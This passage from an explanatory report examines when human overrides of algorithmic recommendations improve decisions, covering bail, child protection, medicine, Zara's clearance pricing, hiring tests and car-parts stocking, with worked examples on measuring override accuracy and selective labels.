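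Bail and child protection mostly lack this feature. When one judge releases someone against a recommendation, that doesn't make it dangerous for another judge to follow one. There may be other reasons to limit overrides in these fields, such as equal treatment or the right of elected politicians to set policy. But overrides wear away equal treatment over many cases, so an agency can review them afterwards and correct the pattern, whereas there is no time to do this when two aircraft are on a collision course.

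### Who chooses the goal

Pilots and the designers of collision-avoidance software both want to prevent collisions. A pilot who ignores an advisory because the other plane is in sight is disputing a fact. KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation* (2026), an opinion piece on a website for doctors, argues that the comparison with medicine fails here because in the hardest cases "the destination itself may be contested".

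Aviation also has conflicts of values, but many of them are settled before take-off by people other than the crew. The minimum equipment list balances safety against delays and lost revenue, and the F-16's designers ranked the pilot's mission above avoiding the ground. A government can try the same approach by setting how a bail recommendation weighs mistaken releases against mistaken detentions, but judges and the public may keep disputing that choice, whereas pilots seldom dispute the need to avoid a collision.

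A simulator can teach a doctor to notice when an AI system has misread a scan, because the instructor knows what the scan shows. But no instructor knows how many harmless people a judge should jail to prevent one crime, so better warnings and more practice can't resolve a dispute over that trade-off. Training could still help the judge tell whether an objection is about the prediction or the trade-off.

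Overrides that follow a patient's wishes fall between these cases. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) state in *Automation complacency* that healthcare decisions belong to patients, and that clinicians' job is to help patients make them. They discuss software that recommends when a patient can leave hospital. It may recommend sending a patient home for physiotherapy without any data on the stairs up to the front door. A doctor who keeps the patient in hospital because of the stairs is acting on a fact the software lacked, as a pilot might.

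Suppose the software recommends a rehabilitation centre because the patient is likely to fall at home. The patient understands the risk but wants to go home anyway, and the doctor agrees. Like a judge who disagrees with how a tool weighs one kind of error against another, the doctor accepts the prediction but rejects the recommendation. But here the patient, rather than the doctor, chose the goal and decided that the risk was acceptable. The patient will also bear most of the harm if the choice goes badly, and can confirm that the doctor understood what they wanted.

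A patient's authority over the goal of treatment has limits. A patient with a dangerous infection can't accept the risk on behalf of the neighbours, and a doctor may attribute their own wishes to a patient. In bail and child protection, nobody has comparable authority over the goal. A defendant can't consent to a risk that falls on strangers, and a parent's wish to avoid an investigation can't settle the matter for the child.

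## How can the accuracy of overrides be measured?

An override rate shows how often people reject a system's output, but not how often they are right to do so. Suppose a system answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them, and people override 90 of its answers, a rate of 9%. Accuracy rises from 90% to 99% if all 90 answers were wrong, but falls to 81% if all 90 were right.

### When overrides improve accuracy

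Now suppose that 40 of the overrides fall on the system's 100 errors and 50 fall on correct outputs. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives a right decision, and overriding a correct output always gives a wrong one. The number of right decisions is therefore

900 + 40 − 50 = 890

and accuracy falls from 90% to 89%.

In general, if people make *k* overrides and *w* of them fall on wrong outputs, they gain *w* right decisions and lose *k* − *w*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when

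*w* > *k* − *w*, or *w*/*k* > 1/2

More than half of the overrides have to fall on wrong outputs. Here, only 40 of the 90 did, or 44%.

These people had some ability to spot errors. They rejected 40% of the errors and less than 6% of the correct outputs, whereas 90 random overrides would have caught only about nine errors. They still lowered accuracy because correct outputs outnumbered errors by nine to one. To break even, they needed to be nine times as likely to override an error as a correct output, but they were only about seven times as likely.

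The same rates of overriding would have helped a weaker system. If the system had been right in only 800 cases, overrides would have corrected 80 errors and introduced about 44 new ones, raising accuracy from 80% to nearly 84%.

The break-even point also moves when one mistake is worse than the other. The bail system in the earlier example treats a mistaken release as four times as bad as a needless jailing. If a judge releases someone the system recommended jailing, the override prevents one unit of harm if the system was wrong and adds four if it was right, so more than 80% of these overrides must be correct to reduce total harm. If a judge jails someone the system recommended releasing, the override prevents four units of harm if the system was wrong and adds one if it was right, so these overrides reduce total harm as long as more than 20% are correct.

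### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers often measure over-reliance as the share of the system's wrong outputs that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its correct outputs that people override. In the example, these are 60% and 5.6%. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that such figures don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

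They therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. This gives two ratios:

relative AI reliance = times people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice ÷ times their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times people kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times their first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Calculating these measures requires people's first answers. Suppose that, in the example, people are right on their own in 800 of the 1,000 cases and never override an output that matches their first answer.

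| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right (900)** | 750, all kept | 150, of which 100 switched to the system's answer |
| **Output wrong (100)** | 50, of which 40 kept their own answer | 50, all kept |

The same 1,000 decisions then produce very different scores.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agree with the system | 910 ÷ 1,000 | 91% |
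| First answers that people changed | 110 ÷ 1,000 | 11% |
| Over-reliance | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 50 ÷ 900 | 5.6% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100 ÷ 150 | 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40 ÷ 50 | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 890 ÷ 1,000 | 89% |

The 60% over-reliance figure overstates how often the system misled people. In 50 of those 60 cases, the person had already made the same mistake, and in only ten did the system's advice lead them to abandon a right answer. Relative self-reliance excludes the 50 shared mistakes, so it better measures how well people resist bad advice. But it misses their failure to notice those mistakes, which would matter to a hospital that employs doctors to catch the software's errors.

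Both ratios look good, but the people and the system together scored 89%, which is better than the people alone (80%) but worse than the system alone (90%). This fails a stricter test from Schemmer and colleagues, who call reliance appropriate only if the combined result beats both the person and the system working separately.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the system's verdict on each one and could then change their answer. For some people, the words that had influenced the verdict were also highlighted. The researchers picked reviews so that half of the verdicts were wrong, although the system was normally right 86% of the time.

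With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a borderline statistically significant difference. Relative self-reliance hardly changed (72% without highlighting and 69% with it). People who saw the highlighting therefore accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice. But their final accuracy was 56%, not reliably better than their accuracy without help, so they failed the stricter test.

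Someone who accepted every piece of advice would score 100% for relative AI reliance and zero for relative self-reliance, so researchers need to report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but they were also less likely to stick to a right answer when the advice was wrong.

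A score that combines accepting correct advice with overriding wrong advice can hide differences between the two. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. However, people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the overall increase is not evidence that they got better at spotting errors.

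Researchers have not agreed on which measures to use. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older approach based on over-reliance and under-reliance, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the AI's influence on each decision was beneficial or harmful. Final accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 studies. Eight studies reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people changed their answers, but neither measure shows whether people were right to do so.

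This makes results hard to compare, since one team could describe the invented example as 60% over-reliance and another as 80% self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI, so their scores may not apply well to a judge or a nurse who uses the same software every day.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these measures require knowing the right answer for every case, which researchers can know in a laboratory but often can't in court. A court never learns how the defendants it jailed would have behaved if released. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decisions themselves determine which outcomes people see.

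An outcome can therefore show that a judge was wrong to release someone against the algorithm's advice, but not that a judge was wrong to jail someone against it. An audit that counted only visible mistakes would make judges who override the algorithm to jail people look better than they are.

Suppose an algorithm would release 100 people. The judge releases 80 of them, of whom 12 offend, and jails the other 20. The algorithm's misconduct rate would have been 12% if none of those 20 had gone on to offend and 32% if all of them had. The 15% rate among the people released doesn't show where in that range the true figure lies, because the judge may have jailed the most dangerous defendants or ones who posed little risk.

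Chart reviewers in hospitals avoid the problem of missing outcomes by judging whether an override was reasonable given the evidence, but the result depends on their criteria. Economists and statisticians have instead looked for ways to estimate those outcomes.

### Comparing judges who see similar defendants

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. Since the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, slightly more than half of all overrides were decisions to detain someone it had recommended releasing. In those cases, nobody could observe how the defendant would have behaved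 if released.

The researchers first had to separate overrides that occur because a judge ranks defendants' risk differently from those that occur because she sets a different threshold for jailing them. A strict judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest and still jail more people. To remove the effect of the threshold, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge's misconduct rate would be the same as the algorithm's if she ranked defendants identically, lower if she ranked them better, and higher if she ranked them worse.

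The algorithm's rate is hard to measure because judges had jailed some of those low-scoring defendants. The researchers estimated it from differences between judges. The court runs day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge hears a case is close to random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants.

1. **Estimate what would happen if everyone below a cut-off went free.** Suppose judges who released 90% of the defendants below some score saw misconduct in 13.0% of those they released, and judges who released 95% saw 13.4%. A straight line through these points reaches 13.8% at a release rate of 100%. The researchers fitted such a line to the real results of all 62 judges, and for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, it did reach 13.8%.
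2. **Repeat this for other cut-offs.** Each cut-off corresponds to a different release rate. Joining the estimates gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from about 70% to 100%.
3. **Compare each judge with the algorithm.** A judge who released just over 80% of defendants and saw misconduct in 16% of them did worse than the algorithm's 13.8%. Judges with few cases can look good or bad by luck, so the researchers adjusted for this before estimating how many judges really did better or worse.

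One study estimated that 90% of judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants released by judges was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates.

Releasing people by lottery would have produced a misconduct rate of about 14.7% at any release rate, and an estimated 69% of judges did worse than that. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, with a standard error of 14.1 points compared with 6.1. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

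The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge can make many good overrides and still do worse than the algorithm, as the people in the invented example did. The study also doesn't show whether any single override was correct, because it can't establish what a particular jailed defendant would have done if released.

### How the better judges differed

The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm, and this doesn't seem to have been luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from the earlier half to be one percentage point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the later half.

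To study what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided them into high-skill and low-skill groups. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the 10% precisely, so the researchers put a judge in the low-skill group only if that judge had at least a 90% probability of underperforming the algorithm. The high-skill group may therefore include some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

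The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, which is further evidence that the override rate is a poor measure of skill. They also had similar years of experience and political affiliations. Police work was the only background that predicted a difference, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges used the algorithm's inputs, such as criminal history, in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those inputs, and the predicted decisions would have led to nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, while the low-skill judges' were worse. This suggests that both groups also used information the algorithm didn't have, but only the high-skill judges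 used it well.

Some of their habits fit this explanation. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. Low-skill judges also set money bail more often, while high-skill judges were more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment. In a survey, low-skill judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

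Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate didn't change noticeably.

Some of the judges' apparent skill in choosing whom to release could instead be skill in choosing treatment conditions. If drug treatment prevents some offences, judges who order it will have lower misconduct rates even if they are no better at predicting who is dangerous.

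Judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything in person. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant questions. Judges who hear more from defendants and their lawyers might have more useful private information.

### What the comparison assumes

The accuracy of the estimates depends on the random assignment of cases and on the line that the researchers extended to a release rate of 100%. Many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line usually didn't have to extend far. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge and assumed the worst or best about everyone beyond that point, they still found that at least 87% of judges underperformed. If they had ignored the random assignment and assumed the worst or best about every jailed defendant,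 the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The method also assumes that judges try to minimise misconduct at whatever release rate they choose. A judge who cares most about violent crime might accept more missed hearings and so look unskilled. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges underperformed. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education level and charge, at least 74% of judges underperformed in every group. It is therefore unlikely that most judges underperformed because they favoured one of these groups, but they may have had other aims that the data don't record.

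### Randomising who sees the recommendation

An experiment can avoid extrapolation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a team including Kosuke Imai randomly chose the bail cases in which the judge would see an algorithm's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to estimate a defendant's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit.

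The judge's decisions still leave some outcomes unobserved, but randomisation makes the two groups of defendants alike. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with these results.

| | Signature bond, no misconduct | Signature bond, misconduct | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone** | 600 | 150 | 250 |
| **Judge with recommendation** | 580 | 140 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many people on cash bail would have behaved well without it. But both groups should contain the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, apart from chance differences. If 20 fewer of these people got a signature bond in the second group, the recommendation must have caused 20 more to receive cash bail they didn't need. It also prevented ten mistaken releases.

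Let *r* be the cost of a needless cash bail decision divided by the cost of a mistaken release. Showing the recommendation reduces the total harm if

20*r* < 10, or *r* < 1/2

If the two mistakes are equally bad, it does more harm than good. The calculation gives the change in the number of mistakes but not the total in either group.

In the real data, showing the recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. Judges agreed with the algorithm in about 70% of cases when they couldn't see its recommendation and about 75% when they could. Ben-Michael and colleagues also separately analyzed cases where the algorithm recommended cash bail and cases where it didn't, and found no clear sign that judges were choosing the right recommendations to override. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research and likewise concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects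 on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The experiment never let the algorithm decide alone, so the results of its decisions would depend on outcomes that nobody saw. In 89 of the 943 cases that judges decided without the recommendation, the judge set cash bail and the algorithm would have chosen a signature bond. The researchers calculated the best and worst results the algorithm could have had, given what they did observe. Even with this uncertainty, both the algorithm and Llama 3, a 2024 language model that the researchers gave the same facts, would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges.

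Whether the judges were better overall depended on how heavily each kind of mistake was weighted. For new violent crime, their decisions were clearly preferable to the algorithm's if a needless cash bail decision was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, it had to be at least 1.63 times as bad. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

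These conclusions assume that the recommendation affected defendants only through the judge's decision, but a judge who told a defendant about a bad score might also have changed how that person behaved. The conclusions also assume that seeing recommendations in some cases didn't change how the judge handled others, which is why the study included only first arrests. Cash bail also isn't the same as jail, since some defendants paid it and went free.

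The algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city did better than most judges there, while a different algorithm in Dane County did worse than the judges. The researchers also asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Dane County algorithm's recommendations unchanged, and it recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges working alone set it for 25%. A more lenient cut-off might have removed much of the algorithm's disadvantage, even if its predictions were no better.

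### What counts as a right decision

Each of these methods requires someone to first define a correct decision. That was easy for the hotel reviews, which were either genuine or fake. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law provided the definition by requiring judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. Angelova and colleagues point out that their method would be harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

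Even if the only goal is to prevent misconduct, a correct decision can be defined in more than one way. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have committed misconduct on a signature bond. Bail therefore counts as correct even for a defendant who would have missed court either way. Scoring only the cases in which bail would have prevented misconduct would require stronger assumptions, because no one can observe the same defendant both with and without bail.

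A judge might release a mother who is likely to miss her hearing because jailing her would put her children into care. If she does miss it, all of these methods count the release as a mistake, even though the judge expected this. Researchers could also take the children's welfare into account, but they would first need to decide how much weight to give it. In child protection, people dispute the goal itself, so researchers would have no agreed outcome to measure.

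## Do overrides improve results in practice?

In field studies, overrides have improved results when staff had information the software lacked, and worsened them when staff followed a habit or worked towards a different target. Few of these studies test overrides directly. Employers rarely let researchers decide at random whose overrides take effect, and only one of the studies described here used such random assignment.

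### Working around a faulty score

The faulty database queries in Allegheny County created an accidental test of whether staff would follow a wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed between August 2016 and December 2017 and compared them with what the hotline's staff did.

Staff overrode the "mandatory" label more often when it was wrong, and also compensated for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate families who should have had the mandatory label, however low the displayed score was. They were less successful with scores that were too high. Those errors made a clear difference to their decisions only in the top band.

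Investigators' later decisions suggest that the staff were right. After visiting a family, an investigator decides whether to open a case and provide services. In the same 11–15 band, investigators opened cases for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others.

However, even a correct score is only the model's estimate. The study shows that staff often made the decision a working tool would have supported, but not that they protected more children. Nobody visited the families staff screened out, and investigators may have opened cases partly because of the same family history that raises the score.

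Most of the errors in the Allegheny tool's scores were also small. In the experiment with nursing students, by contrast, misleading predictions led people to misjudge patients they could otherwise have assessed correctly. The Allegheny staff had learned to do the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined later would have done as well.

Transcripts of other caseworkers' discussions give some idea of how people choose which scores to follow. In *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine Generated Risk Scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. One reason they gave for departing from a score was that the algorithm relied too much on the past.

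### A score that teams could ignore

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that tested the effect of giving child protection workers a risk score they were free to disregard. The trial followed 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected households, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated each child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

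The score summarised the family's past records and didn't take the new allegation into account. The teams knew this, and their notes show that they looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They combined six types of visit that doctors and researchers link to maltreatment, such as those for injuries or drug exposure, into an index. Children whose teams could see the score averaged 0.05 standard deviations lower on this index than other children (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but this result was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068).

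The teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score, and having it didn't make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. The improvement seems to have come from better choices among children with similar scores.

The best evidence on whether the score helped teams identify children in danger comes from the children they decided not to investigate. Randomisation made the initial risks similar for children whose teams had the score and those whose teams didn't, and the agency didn't investigate these families after the first report. If uninvestigated children later came to less harm in one group, that group's teams must have been better at picking out those in danger. The harm index for uninvestigated children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, though the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries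 on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't.

A team can have good reason not to investigate a child with a high score. In this county, a score of 20 meant a 48% chance of entering foster care and a score of 15 meant a 14% chance. Suppose a child who scores 20 already has a caseworker, so another investigation would lower the risk only from 48% to 46%. The mother of a child who scores 15 has a violent new partner, and an investigation would lower that child's risk from 14% to 8%, which is three times the reduction. The county's teams may have reasoned this way, since the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

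The trial tested access to a score rather than overrides, but one comparison comes close to testing them. It looks at children who had the top score of 20 but whom teams chose not to investigate. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 above it when they could (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams that saw a 20 and declined to investigate therefore seem to have usually had a good reason, and Grimon and Mills conclude that mandatory investigations for such scores would have added little.

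The law did not allow a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have performed. They assumed that it would select the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, and that children whom the teams investigated but the algorithm would not have selected would have been no worse off without an investigation. Although the second assumption favors the algorithm, it did no better than teams that had the score if investigations had effects of a realistic size. The difference was too uncertain to show that the teams were better.

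In Northampton County, supervisors with access to a risk score followed it more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) describes a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment, whereas the Colorado trial found no clear change in later reports. Scores can therefore help whether staff act on them directly or use them as a prompt to look harder at the case.

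### What college advisers knew about their students

Advisers at Georgia State University used software that flagged students at academic risk, but decided for themselves how to help. In an intensive advising programme, five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and recorded which of 20 types of help they gave. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so an adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together. The student got high grades that semester.

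Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, call help like this "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

- It improves the student's results.
- The adviser chose it because of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.
- It works better for this student because of that information.

The last condition excludes help that would have benefited any student equally, such as a course in which everyone gets an A.

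The researchers looked for signs of this in the records. Suppose two students have the same background and grades, but an adviser sends only one of them to a careers counsellor. If students who are referred get different results from matching students who aren't, then the referrals affected the results, the advisers knew something relevant that the data left out, or both. Five types of help showed such a difference. From this, the researchers estimate that advisers plausibly used expertise to target about two in three of their interventions. The advisers' notes support this, because they mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

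The test can't prove that the advisers' choices helped. An adviser who notices a family emergency may offer a student extra support, and the student may still get poor grades that would have been worse without that support. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of students' data, advisers' actions and later results are never enough on their own to show whether the choices helped, because different causes can produce identical records.

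The researchers also had no access to the risk scores, so they couldn't see when an adviser departed from one. Their study shows that advisers probably had useful private information, which a good override requires, but it doesn't measure any overrides.

In a randomised trial, the programme as a whole raised students' average grades after four years and their graduation rate after six at Georgia State. But none of the ten other institutions in the trial had significant gains, so software and intensive advising don't guarantee a good result.

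### Clearance prices at Zara

The fashion chain Zara gave its managers software that recommended how much to cut prices during clearance sales. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* describes Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca's study of seven of these sales. In a pilot, managers who followed the recommendations raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, and Zara introduced the software worldwide.

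Managers then began to override the software, sometimes more than half the time. They cut prices when it recommended no change, or by more than it recommended. Revenue was lower for managers who overrode it more often.

The software set prices to maximize revenue by the end of the sale, while managers received weekly reports on stock and tried to sell what was left as soon as possible. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. If it sells 50 at €50 and then another 40 at €30, it takes €3,700. If it cuts the price to €30 immediately, it sells all 100 but takes only €3,000. A manager who looks only at the remaining stock will prefer the second plan.

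Managers also overrode the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. Zara later changed its dashboards to show managers how much revenue they had earned and to make the figures easier to interpret. After the change, the managers who had overridden the software the most began to follow it more.

The link between overrides and lower revenue doesn't prove that overrides caused the loss. Managers in places with weak demand might have cut prices more, and might have earned less even without overrides. The pilot and the mismatch between the two targets make it more plausible that overrides caused at least part of the loss.

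### Hiring against a test

Managers who often hired against the results of a job test ended up with employees who left sooner. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green (the best), yellow or red. Managers could consider the rating alongside interviews and CVs and hire whomever they preferred.

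The test itself was useful, as new employees stayed about 25% longer after companies introduced it. This mattered to the companies because the first several weeks of the job were paid training, and half of the employees whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days.

To measure overrides, the researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone instead of a higher-rated applicant, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose six green applicants and four lower-rated yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. The manager has made four exceptions, because four greens were passed over for the yellow. The maximum is 18, since hiring three yellows would have passed over six greens each time. The exception rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, which was the average in the study.

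The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test began. Compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicant pools, managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

The researchers could measure output per hour for about a quarter of all the people hired. In that group, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers in return for shorter stays.

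The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overridden the test. The pattern persisted when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely to happen.

They also compared the people managers hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same pool whom the company hired in a later month. Greens whom managers had first passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed 4% longer than those yellows, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These are averages, so some exceptions may still have been good decisions.

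### Old and new car parts

A car-parts retailer ran the most direct test of overrides. Its software flagged poorly selling products for shops to remove, but the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) compares shops where the retailer applied the buyers' overrides with shops where it ignored them.

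George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a retailer's 12-month trial of overrides in randomly chosen shops, covering more than 30,000 products. Overall, the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%. They raised profit by more than 23% for products that were new to the market, but lowered it for established and declining products, which made up most of the range.

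Buyers often talked to manufacturers and could get information about new parts that the software didn't have. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its repairs and buy parts directly from manufacturers, so a manufacturer knows which parts are failing before the retailer has sold any.

A company could therefore do better by allowing some overrides than by allowing all or none. Suppose new products would bring in 10% of profit without overrides, and overrides raise that part by 23%. For total profit to fall by 5.77%, overrides must lower profit on everything else by *x*, where

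0.1 × 23% − 0.9*x* = −5.77%

This gives *x* of about 9%. If the company accepted overrides only for new products, it would avoid that loss and raise total profit by 2.3%.

### Why the results differ

The buyers' private information helped with new parts, but they also overrode the software on old ones. They seem not to have known where their advantage over the software ended.

This fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Grimon and Mills cite its suggestion that the combination is more likely to succeed when people have more expertise than the algorithm and know where that expertise lies. The Colorado tool left out the new allegation, which made it clearer to the teams that judging it was their job.

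Having information that the algorithm lacks doesn't guarantee that a person's overrides will improve results. Hiring managers interviewed applicants, which gave them information the test didn't cover, but their exceptions were still associated with worse results. In the mid-Atlantic city, both the better and the worse bail judges seemed to use information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges benefited from it.

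People have the clearest advantage in cases unlike those in the system's data. A new car part has no sales history, and managers in the separate study of stocking decisions also predicted demand better for new products. In Colorado, almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those where the team's notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Teams with the score were more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior", which suggests they were comparing the family's present situation with its past. However, children in complicated cases came to more harm on average, so there was more harm to prevent.

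Feedback can show people which of their overrides work if it measures the right thing. Zara's managers got plenty of feedback, but it was about stock. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from a bad choice.

Incentives can lead people to override an algorithm even when they have no useful information to add. A hiring manager may favour applicants who share their interests. The managers who stocked independent car-parts shops tended to give cautious owners what they wanted. Better predictions would not change either motive.

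These explanations come from comparing different workplaces, and the studies also measured different things. The Colorado trial compared people who had a score with people who didn't, while the car-parts experiment compared the software's decisions with and without overrides. Both results could hold in the same organisation, where a score might improve people's decisions overall even though some of their overrides reduce the benefit.

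### What the studies counted as success

An override can look like a failure because the researchers measured only what the system was trying to achieve. The table compares the two.

| Setting | What the system predicted or aimed for | What the researchers used to judge decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Another report, or foster care | The corrected score, and whether investigators opened a case |
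| Colorado child protection | Foster care | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
| Georgia State advising | Academic risk | Grades and whether students stayed enrolled |
| Zara clearance sales | Clearance revenue | Clearance revenue |
| Hiring | Performance in the job | Time in the job, and output per hour for some employees |
| Car parts | Demand for each product | Profit |

Zara's managers were judged only by the software's goal. If a manager cleared a rack early to make room for the new season's clothes, the lost clearance revenue would count against the override, but any extra sales of new clothes would not be counted. The Allegheny study relied heavily on the tool's own corrected score, and the college study used outcomes close to the ones the risk model was meant to predict. The hiring study mostly measured how long hires stayed, a benefit that the test's vendor advertised.

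The Colorado trial looked furthest beyond the outcome its system was designed to predict. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams chose, without clearly reducing harm to those children. Foster care figures would not have shown this. The score also appeared to correct a bias in the teams' decisions. Teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they couldn't see the score, but at similar rates when they could. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

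## How can an override made for values or trust be assessed?

Suppose a judge releases a defendant with a 25% risk of offending because she thinks needless jailing is worse than the bail system assumes. She expects about one in four such defendants to offend, so whether this one does can't show if her decision was right. Outcomes over many cases can show whether the risk scores are accurate, but not how to weigh needless jailing against crimes by released defendants.

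Overrides made to keep people's trust are also hard to assess because agencies often don't record their effect on trust. When a screener sends no investigator to a family that asked for help, the agency may later learn whether the child came to harm, but that doesn't show whether the neighbours are still willing to call the agency.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can start by checking the facts behind the override. For example, a judge who releases a mother to keep her children out of care has made a mistake if their father lives with them and can look after them.

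A person who is allowed to override a system also needs the authority to weigh the value in question. A patient can accept a risk to their own health, but a judge's discretion may be narrower. Dyevre notes that the judges in one study of bail had to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. In such a court, releasing the mother for her children's sake would exceed the judge's authority, even if most people sympathised.

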